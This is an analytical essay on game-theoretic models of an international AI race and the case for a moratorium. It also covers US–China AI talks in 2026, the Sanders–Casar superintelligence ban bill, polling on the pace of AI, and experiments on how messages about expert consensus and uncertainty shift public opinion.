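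States compete for more than profit, and many critics of a moratorium think each state would always do better by racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that whether racing is better depends on how bad it would be to lose control of AI. Two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

In one model, a leading state and a laggard each decide once whether to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to build superintelligence first, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that nobody can control the result. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that wins safely is worth nothing if the winner takes everything, and more if the benefits spread. If control is lost, each state loses C, which can be greater than 1.

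Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations.

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Each state pauses, whatever the other does |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to, and otherwise races |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Preemption | Both race |

Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and luck plays only a small part. The formulas then imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced.

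Subversion can occur only when one state is ahead of the other. If the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, the laggard can raise its chance from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses. When C is 2, the leader still prefers to pause because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard prefers to race.

Greater doubt about who will win leaves more room for a pause. In the evenly matched contest, a state that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. If luck matters twice as much, it raises its chance only to 68 percent, and it still faces a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins. Racing now brings a smaller advantage for the same danger. The level of C at which a joint pause becomes possible falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and the level at which a state would pause alone falls from 8.9 to 2.2. (Roussel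 and colleagues describe this as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one side always wins, so what varies is the role of luck.)

Uncertainty about who will win the race helps cooperation, whereas uncertainty about the threshold for danger undermined it in the poker-chip experiment. Telling governments that any competitor could win may therefore encourage more restraint than telling them that the threshold is unknown.

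The moratorium in the model is milder than most real proposals. There, a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, and if it does, the result is perfectly safe. A real moratorium would delay the benefits for everyone and might not make the technology safe in the end, so it would be harder to justify than the modeled one.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly see a loss of control as costly. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and a series of international summits. The polls measure only stated support, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. This evidence shows that concern has spread since 2023, but it doesn't establish that the governments that would have to pause have a high enough estimate of C.

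### What rivals know about each other

States may also be unsure of their rivals' capabilities, or even their own. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) vary what two states know before each decides how much to invest in safety. Investing more lowers the chance of disaster if the state wins the race, but also lowers its chance of winning.

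A race between two states is at least as safe when neither knows even its own capability as when each knows only its own. A state that can't tell whether it is ahead doesn't know whether taking more risks would help it. States that know their own capability and believe they are behind take more risks to catch up.

When rival states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if the gap is wide but cut back on safety to get ahead if it is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are safer overall when this information is open than when it is private, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. In that case, the danger from close races outweighs the benefit of revealing wide gaps.

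Two events from the Cold War illustrate how learning about a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Better information might have prevented some of that rush. But when the Soviet Union openly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that its rival was closer than it had thought and sped up its own satellite programme, which had been a low priority. These cases hardly test the theory, since both involved the same two countries at about the same time.

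Fudenberg and Koh view openness more favourably because the firms in their model can respond to what they see. If one firm speeds up, its rival can punish it by racing. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state chooses only once, so it can learn how close the contest is but cannot punish a rival. Inspectors might capture the benefit of openness and avoid some of the danger by reporting whether a developer has kept to an agreed pace, without revealing how close it is to its rivals.

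It is also unclear whether holding a rival back makes a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile uses a risky technology only if it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is already close will cut corners to get ahead, so the danger to both sides falls if it catches up. A government that restricts its rival's access to chips could therefore make reckless use of AI more or less likely, depending on how hostile and capable the rival is.

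### Adding disagreement to the models

The players in these models can be uncertain about many things, but they share the same view of the danger.

| Model | What the players may not know | What they agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | The rival's unreleased capabilities | The safety threshold and the hazard above it |
| Roussel and colleagues | Who will win | The 15% chance of losing control, and its cost |
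| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Their own or their rival's capability | How much each investment in safety reduces the chance of disaster |

So none of them models expert disagreement. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs about it to later work. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closer in an extension where some states mind a disaster less than others. They suggest that autocracies might mind it less, and find that a democracy facing such a rival chooses less safety than it would against another democracy. B was in a similar position in the opening game, where it raced because A was going to race.

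We can put the estimates of 2 and 30 percent into the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, leaving the speed gained by racing unchanged. In the evenly matched contest with little luck, the state that estimates the danger at 30 percent would keep a joint pause if the harm from losing control were at least 0.3 times the value of a safe win. The state that estimates it at 2 percent would do so only if the harm were more than 18 times that value. If both put the harm at twice the value of a safe win, the state with the lower estimate races. The other then races too, because it would pause alone only if the harm were above about 3.1 times that value.

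In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disagreement about the danger would probably matter most when the less worried firm is ahead. A worried leader can keep the most advanced AI at the safety threshold for as long as its lead lasts, but a worried follower can't control how far the leader goes. A proper analysis would also need a rule for how the firms change their beliefs as years pass without a disaster.

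A state that is not afraid of AI may still keep an agreement because it is afraid of its rival. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyse an agreement that states verify through tamper-resistant devices in AI chips. If one state breaks it, both race, and the loser gets nothing. The agreement is worth 1 to each state and winning the race is worth U. A state should keep the agreement if

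U × (1 − p) × (its chance of winning) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie also give both states the same p, but their formula can be applied to each separately. If U is 1.5, a state that puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent should keep the agreement unless breaking it would give it more than a 68 percent chance of winning. For a state that puts it at 30 percent, the threshold is 95 percent. If inspectors catch violations quickly enough to keep the race close to even, both states should comply despite the fifteenfold difference in their estimates.

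The result depends heavily on how much the states want to win. If U is 2.5 and the race would be even, only the worried state still complies. Aarne and Petrie also treat defeat by a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe, which they admit is unrealistic. A state that expected to survive defeat reasonably well would be more tempted to break the agreement.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

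The United States and China agreed to hold a formal dialogue about advanced AI when President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. The White House said that the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two leaders also agreed to create a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

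On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected.

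Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on managing AI safety.

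The next day, Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both Bessent and Xinhua, China's state news agency. The quoted Xinhua passage reports Xi's general call for human control but does not mention military decisions. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

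None of these reported commitments limits how fast either country develops AI. A rule that keeps humans in charge of military decisions restricts how armed forces use AI, but a country could follow it while racing to build more capable systems. Two governments could both accept such a rule even if one put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent and the other at 30 percent, so their agreement reveals little about what either believes.

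To sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm needs to know how capable its rival's unreleased systems are. A warning about an accident, sent through the incident channel, need not reveal this. It could still give both governments the same evidence about the danger, and shared testing methods could help them interpret it in the same way. A joint pause would become easier if their estimates converged on a high level of danger, but both governments would have less reason to want one if they converged on a low level.

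Trump's reluctance to add guardrails fits several positions in the opening game. A leader who thought the chance of disaster was 2 percent would refuse to pause because racing looked better. One who thought it was 16 percent might refuse because either side would gain by cheating, and one who thought it was 30 percent might refuse because he did not trust the other side to stop. Better evidence about the danger might change the first leader's mind, but the other two would also need a way to check what their rival was doing.

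## What the public supports, and what it would give up

Polling suggests that most Americans disagree with President Trump about the pace of AI. In September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", while 27 percent said the pace was "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast", and that 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

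Earlier polls had similar results. In February, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and YouGov (2026) reports 71 percent in May. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in which 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Voters have become more worried since then. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* puts the share who were extremely or very worried about AI at 63 percent in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. The polls show no matching rise in the share who want a slower pace, although their questions differ too much for a precise comparison.

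### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

People can have a view about the pace of AI without supporting a particular policy. The Sanders–Casar bill is the most demanding policy that pollsters have recently asked Americans about, and its text is much more specific than a poll question can be.

The House version would apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, the same threshold the European Union uses to impose extra obligations. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. Until the department had its staff and rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) adds that some offenders could be banned from the industry for ten years.

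Sanders' bill would allow developers to operate only under a federal charter and give regulators unrestricted access to their AI systems, premises and employees, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Casar said the bill would ban AI that builds AI but would not take away anyone's ChatGPT.

Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the permanent ban covers any AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so.

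Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. Both versions were still in committee in early November. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, said a pause and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

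Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal in September, before the sponsors introduced it. Sixty-eight percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and 63 percent among Republicans. Common Dreams paraphrases the question as a temporary pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The paraphrase doesn't mention prison terms or any cost.

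Respondents gave one answer to two policies, so we don't know how many would have supported either the pause or the ban on its own. This matters because in a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September, most respondents wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The bill would stop the most advanced development until the department was ready. Some people probably support a "temporary pause" because they think of it as a way of slowing down, and might feel differently if it lasted for years.

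### How a survey can overstate support

A survey's earlier questions and answer options can push people towards one answer on policy. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked registered voters what should be done about "risks from advanced AI" (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). The voters could choose to pause, slow, maintain or accelerate development, so two of the four options meant going slower and only one meant going faster. They had just rated the likelihood and impact of 18 dangers, including terrorist attacks and the collapse of civilisation. Someone who had never thought about the pace of AI would have found it easy to choose caution.

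Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which is called agreement bias. We can estimate its effect from a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults, analysed in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). Respondents rated two opposite statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and the other began "I oppose".

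Someone who gives the first statement a 6 should give the second a 2, so if people had answered consistently, the two average scores would have added up to 8. The averages were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30. Reversing the second score (8 − 3.40) gives 4.60, and the midpoint between 4.60 and 4.90 is 4.75. Agreement bias therefore seems to have raised measured support by about 0.15 points, too little to explain why support was above the neutral score of 4.

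The same survey asked about bans on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. Average support for each was between 4.64 and 4.82. The survey had no opposite versions of these statements to compare them with, but a bias of 0.15 points would leave all three averages above 4 too.

Low salience, which means that people seldom think about an issue or care more about others, is harder to correct for. They may have no opinion until a pollster asks for one. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 55 percent said slowing AI down would be good, 13 percent said it would be bad, and 32 percent were unsure or didn't answer. But when the pollsters asked whether it was more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, only about 4 percent didn't choose. So at least 28 percent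 of the sample gave no view on slowing down but picked a side on the second question.

Those people were not necessarily answering at random, since someone can care about safety without knowing whether slowing down would improve it. The figures in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* also imply that at least 18 percent of respondents put safety first but did not say that slowing down would be good. Not everyone who favours "safe and responsible" AI should therefore be counted as a supporter of slowing down.

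Support can also look firmer than it is when pollsters ask about each goal separately. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation, so at least three in ten must have said both. We don't know which goal they would give up if a law advanced one at the expense of the other.

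### Questions that name a cost

Some polls do make people choose. The table compares questions about only the pace of AI or the policy with questions that also include something people might lose.

| Poll | Possible loss in the question | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | None | 64% too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | None | 55% slowing is good | 13% slowing is bad |
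| Data for Progress, September 2026 | None in the published description | 68% support the proposal | 25% oppose it |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Slower progress | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% | 23% |

Support for caution is slightly higher when the question names a loss, though one would expect it to be lower if people dislike giving things up. The most likely explanation is that these questions also make caution sound more attractive. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes the Harris question as a choice between getting AI right, even if progress is slower, and rushing it at the risk of mistakes. That wording favours caution because few people want mistakes. In the Fox News poll, the cautious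 answer was a "careful approach" to managing risks, which a company could claim to follow without delaying anything.

The age pattern also differs between polls. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 91 percent of baby boomers chose caution in the Harris poll, compared with 74 percent of Generation Z. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more cautious than those aged 65 and over. Opinion may have shifted in the seven months between the polls, but a reversal this large suggests that the wording or the sample also mattered.

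Most CBS News respondents who wanted slower AI development also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Both could happen if China slowed down too, so these respondents might support a treaty but oppose a pause by the United States alone. The Data for Progress question, as published, does not distinguish between a treaty and a pause by the United States alone.

A conjoint experiment offers a fairer test. People choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can measure the effect of each feature separately. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology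 firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents first read a short text that gave both the benefits and the risks of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare.

People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about 56 percent of the time compared with 44 percent. Both figures are close to 50 partly because the two proposals in a pair had the same aim about 43 percent of the time. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60 percent of the time. That is a clear preference, but much weaker than the 77 or 80 percent in the polls. Part of the difference may be because the conjoint experiment presented innovation as a worthwhile goal instead of tying it to haste. The conjoint results also include people who failed an attention check, and careless answers push the results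 towards 50 percent.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. In China it was so small that it could be due to chance. People in five countries preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the United States, where people had no clear preference, and China, where they preferred national rules. These are the two countries that matter most for an AI treaty.

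Even this experiment did not test whether people would give up anything definite. Innovation is a vague benefit that mostly goes to someone else, whereas a pause could delay a cure or shrink a pension. After Ansari called for a pause, a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because AI-powered research might save his life.

A willingness-to-pay survey could tell three randomly chosen groups that a pause would cost their household $20, $200 or $2,000 a year, then compare support across the groups. None of the questions in the table gives a sum of money. The sacrifices that economists discuss can be very large. In Jones's main case, the best policy was to spend 15.8 percent of national output every year, which is well over $10,000 per American. Majority support for caution over haste doesn't show that people would accept a sacrifice of that size. Willingness-to-pay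 answers would be better evidence, but they would still measure only stated support, since respondents don't actually have to pay.

### Whether people who see more danger want more restriction

Perceived risk was the best predictor of support for restriction in the survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed. They measured it with four statements: that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that it might harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations. They compared people who were similar in age, sex, income, education, politics and several kinds of trust.

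Bullock and colleagues found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk (about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale) scored, on average, 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI down (roughly three-quarters of a point) and 0.59 higher on support for bans (roughly one point). Adding perceived risk to the analysis raised the explained share of the variation in support for bans from 20 to 46 percent.

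Trust mattered less, but people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to support restrictions, and people who trusted AI systems were less likely to. The first result makes sense if people consider whether a restriction would work, since an ineffective one is harder to justify at any level of risk. In May 2026, two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

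A comparison of voters and experts suggests the same. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed 396 voters and 118 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The voters rated the 18 dangers as both likelier and more harmful than the experts did, and in the statistical model the gap was about twice as large for harm as for likelihood. The voters also wanted slower development. However, the experts differed from the voters in many other ways, since most were young men whose careers depended on AI. Fewer than 2 percent of the 8,000 researchers invited took part.

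None of this shows that seeing more danger causes people to support restrictions. Someone who already dislikes technology companies may want to restrain them and call AI dangerous for that reason. Losing work to a chatbot could make a person both more afraid of AI and more supportive of a ban. A tendency to agree with any statement could also produce some of the correlation, because agreeing was the cautious answer to all four statements about risk and all three about bans. The weaker link with support for slowing AI down, where one of the three statements was reversed, fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that their data could not test cause and effect. To test that, researchers have to change what some people believe about the danger, as in experiments that vary the message people read.

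It is also unclear which dangers people have in mind. In 2023, average agreement that AI was likely to cause human extinction was 3.86, just below neutral, while average support for each ban was above neutral. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published in October 2026, 33 percent of Americans saw a high risk of extinction from AI, 65 percent saw a high risk of many jobs being lost, and 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). If that sample resembles the one Data for Progress used, at least half of the people who support a ban on superintelligence do not think the risk of extinction is high.

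Their position can still be consistent. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, said that even a 5 percent chance of a bioweapon, an entrenched dictatorship or a rogue AI hacker taking down the economy was too great and called for a pause. Many people would not describe 5 percent as a "high risk". Others may want to protect jobs. A truck driver in Minnesota told AP that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking over his route. His support for a slower pace might disappear if a law protected drivers but did not restrict superintelligence.

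### Whether being unsure has an effect of its own

The polls and correlations so far concern how much danger people see. They don't show whether uncertainty about that danger also affects support for precaution. If two people have the same best estimate of the danger and both dislike unknown odds, as most of Ellsberg's subjects did, the less certain person should want more precaution.

Lundgren and Tallberg come closest to testing this, because they asked separately whether AI is an opportunity or a risk for society and how predictable its consequences are. People who found AI less predictable preferred safety over innovation more strongly, as did people who found it riskier and people who expected it to affect them personally.

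But Lundgren and Tallberg compared the groups on one characteristic at a time. People who find AI unpredictable may also find it more dangerous, and that perceived danger alone could explain their preference. Randomly varying the proposals shows how their features affect people's choices, but it doesn't rule out this explanation, because respondents' beliefs about AI were not randomly assigned. "Unpredictable" could also mean several things, such as not knowing how likely a catastrophe is, not knowing how bad it would be, or hearing experts contradict one another.

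A sharper test would be to ask each person for a best estimate of the danger and for the lowest and highest figures they consider plausible. Two people might both say 10 percent, one with a range of 8 to 12 percent and the other with a range of zero to 40. If people with wider ranges wanted more precaution than others with the same best estimate, uncertainty would have an effect that the best estimate does not explain. Existing surveys can hide this uncertainty. In the 2023 survey, researchers scored "not sure" answers about whether AI companies put safety before profit as 4 out of 7, halfway between yes and no.

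Comparing two polls about the pace of AI gives a rough indication of which way undecided people lean. In Pew's February 2026 poll, 63 percent said "too fast", 19 percent "about right" and 2 percent "too slow", while 16 percent were not sure. In the AP-NORC poll in September, almost everyone picked a pace, with 64 percent saying "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". If the two samples are comparable, people who would have said they were unsure mostly chose one of the less cautious answers when they had to decide. A dislike of unknown odds would predict the opposite. However, different people answered the two polls seven months apart, and someone can be unsure about the right pace without being unsure about the danger.

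## How messages about risk and expert disagreement change opinion

People who see more danger in AI tend to want more restriction, but surveys can't show whether changing someone's view of the danger would change their support for restrictions. To find out, researchers randomly assign people different messages and compare their answers afterwards. Most of these experiments concern climate change, and many test the message that 97 percent of climate scientists agree humans are causing it.

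### From perceived agreement to policy support

Most people never examine the evidence on climate change themselves. As Rode (2021) explains, they treat agreement among scientists as a sign of how strong that evidence is. The gateway belief model describes how a consensus message might then lead to support for a policy:

1. The message raises a person's estimate of the share of scientists who agree.
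2. The higher estimate strengthens the person's belief that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and makes him or her more worried about it.
3. The stronger beliefs and the extra worry increase support for public action.

*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first national experiment on the model. In it, 1,104 Americans answered questions at the beginning and end of a survey, and most saw some version of the 97 percent message in between. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points compared with a control group.

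The later steps were much weaker. Each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it and 0.07 points more worry, all on 100-point scales. Each extra point of worry went with 0.19 points more support for action, and each extra point of either belief with 0.08. Combining all these links, including a small effect of the beliefs on worry, the original 12.8-point increase in perceived agreement would raise support by about half a point. Average support rose by 1.7 points during the survey, so these links account for less than a third of the increase.

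Random assignment also tests only the first step, so it doesn't show that worry increased support for action. People who became more worried also became more supportive, but something else could have changed both answers. For example, some people may have felt they were expected to sound more concerned the second time.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* had a larger sample, with 10,527 people. A third of them read the 97 percent message, a third read a longer version and a third read neither. The table shows how far the 97 percent message moved people's answers, in standard deviations.

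| Outcome | Effect of the 97 percent message |
|---|---|
| Estimated share of scientists who agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

An effect of 0.47 means a typical person who read the message gave a higher estimate of agreement than about 68 percent of the control group. For support, the equivalent figure is 51 percent, where 50 means no effect. The true effect on support could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative (−0.03) to slightly positive (0.08).

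This small effect is consistent with the gateway model, which never implied a much larger one. If people's support for action has a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the half-point rise in the 2015 experiment is also an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. Both experiments therefore indicate that one message can correct what people think scientists believe while leaving their policy views almost unchanged.

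The participants may have been harder to persuade than the general public. The researchers recruited them mainly through social media, 68 percent had a university degree, and on average they already estimated scientific agreement at 85 percent. The message did more to correct the estimates of people who had not heard it before, who distrusted climate scientists or who leaned right, largely because their estimates were further off at the start.

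The longer version, which added that 88 percent of surveyed experts consider climate change a crisis, made people no more worried or supportive than the 97 percent message alone. Participants had already guessed 84 percent, so they learned little from it. The researchers also suggest that 88 percent may not be enough agreement to persuade people. If so, similar messages about AI would have a serious problem, because AI researchers are far from 88 percent agreement on how large the danger is.

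### What listeners infer about the experts

A person who hears that 97 percent of scientists agree might infer that the scientists are right, or that they share a bias. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) tested which inference people make. They asked 847 Americans to imagine that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, participants rated their own belief and the skill and bias of the scientists on each side.

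Belief rose by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale for each additional percentage point of agreement among scientists, or by about 12 points as agreement rose from 50 to 99 percent. When agreement was higher, people also rated the scientists in the majority as both more skilled and more biased. In a statistical model, changes in these ratings accounted for about 45 percent of the effect on belief. The share was 40 percent in a second sample and only 9 percent in a third, so it is unclear how much the ratings usually matter.

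About a quarter of participants tended to believe less in human-caused climate change as expert agreement rose. When agreement went from 97 to 99 percent, 54 percent of this group lowered their belief, perhaps because they found near-unanimity suspicious. But if such a small increase had almost no effect, random variation in people's answers would also produce a drop in about half of them.

Some participants in the wider experiment also read a paragraph about the long history of climate science. This raised their belief by another 2.4 points, and they probably rated the scientists in the majority as more skilled. Research on catastrophic AI risk is much younger, so its experts can't point to a similarly long history to reassure people.

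Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes a US survey in which people rated AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. Ratings of AI scientists did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025. They were less divided by party than ratings of climate scientists.

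A consensus message from AI scientists might therefore meet less partisan resistance than one from climate scientists, but the public trusts AI scientists' judgement less. It is unclear how this would affect a warning from them. Some listeners might find it more believable because the scientists would be admitting a problem with their own work, while others might see no reason to trust the people who created the problem.

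*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments that tested the gateway model on AI, but with a favourable message. Messages about scientific agreement raised perceived agreement, which in turn led to more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. These changes increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. Beliefs mattered more when scientists seemed bad at working together, and hope mattered more when they seemed good at it. As in the 2015 climate experiment, these effects are indirect, and random assignment of the message alone can't show that the later steps are causal.

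If publicising expert agreement changes opinion about AI, both sides of the debate can use it. A company could truthfully publicise experts' agreement that AI will help medicine, and a campaign group could do the same with their agreement that AI's dangers need more study.

### When the audience hears about dissent

*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) tested how hearing about different levels of scientific disagreement over an environmental problem affected the opinions of 1,000 Americans. Even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen conclude that people assume scientists almost all agree unless someone tells them otherwise. A campaign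 that publicises 80 percent agreement could therefore win less support than one that doesn't mention the experts.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 gateway experiment, in which Americans initially estimated agreement among climate scientists at only 67 percent. Perhaps people assume that experts agree about an unfamiliar problem, but not about one they have heard people argue over. The public has heard many arguments about AI, so many people may already expect AI experts to disagree. A message reporting 80 percent agreement might reassure them.

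Adding sceptics to a message also increases the disagreement people hear about and reduces the number of scientists who they hear think the problem is real. Suppose one group hears that all 100 scientists consider a problem real, and another hears that 80 do and 20 don't. Support could be lower in the second group simply because the evidence looks weaker, rather than because the scientists disagree.

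In the insurance experiment by Cabantous and colleagues, insurers set higher prices when advice about floods and hurricanes conflicted, even though the average estimate stayed the same. This suggests that disagreement can increase caution. But insurers already know that hurricanes exist, and they can charge customers for the extra uncertainty. When scientists disagree about whether a problem exists at all, voters may decide to wait for a clearer answer, particularly if they would have to pay for the precaution themselves.

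### Admitting uncertainty without disagreement

Scientists can also be uncertain without contradicting one another. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in them. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

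| What people read | Average trust in the number | Average trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A single figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a vague statement of uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically clear difference to trust in the number or its source, while the vague statement reduced both. In a second experiment, which used only the unemployment figure, a range twice as wide had little further effect. The vague statement again reduced trust in the number but did not clearly reduce trust in the source. A later study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that a vague statement reduced trust more than a range did, and advises communicators to avoid phrases such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

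An AI researcher who says that "nobody really knows" how dangerous AI is might therefore lose more trust than one who says the chance of a catastrophe is between 1 and 20 percent. But the unemployment range extended only about 5 percent either side of the estimate, whereas the top of the researcher's range is 20 times the bottom. The experiment was also about facts from the past and present, while the probability of an AI catastrophe is a judgement about the future. Readers may trust a range less if it couldn't have come from a count or measurement.

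Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, compared 48 experiments and found that the effects depended on the kind of uncertainty. Most of the harmful effects came from telling people that scientists disagreed, which never had a positive effect. Error ranges and probabilities had no negative effects. The same researchers' national experiment (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) found smaller differences. Mentioning uncertainty usually had no significant effect, though disagreement occasionally had a small negative one.

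A newer analysis casts doubt on such a sharp contrast. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that disagreement worsened attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations and numerical uncertainty by 0.15. Neither affected how credible people found the information. Someone could therefore find a forecast of 1 to 20 percent as credible as a forecast of exactly 10 percent, but be slightly less persuaded by it.

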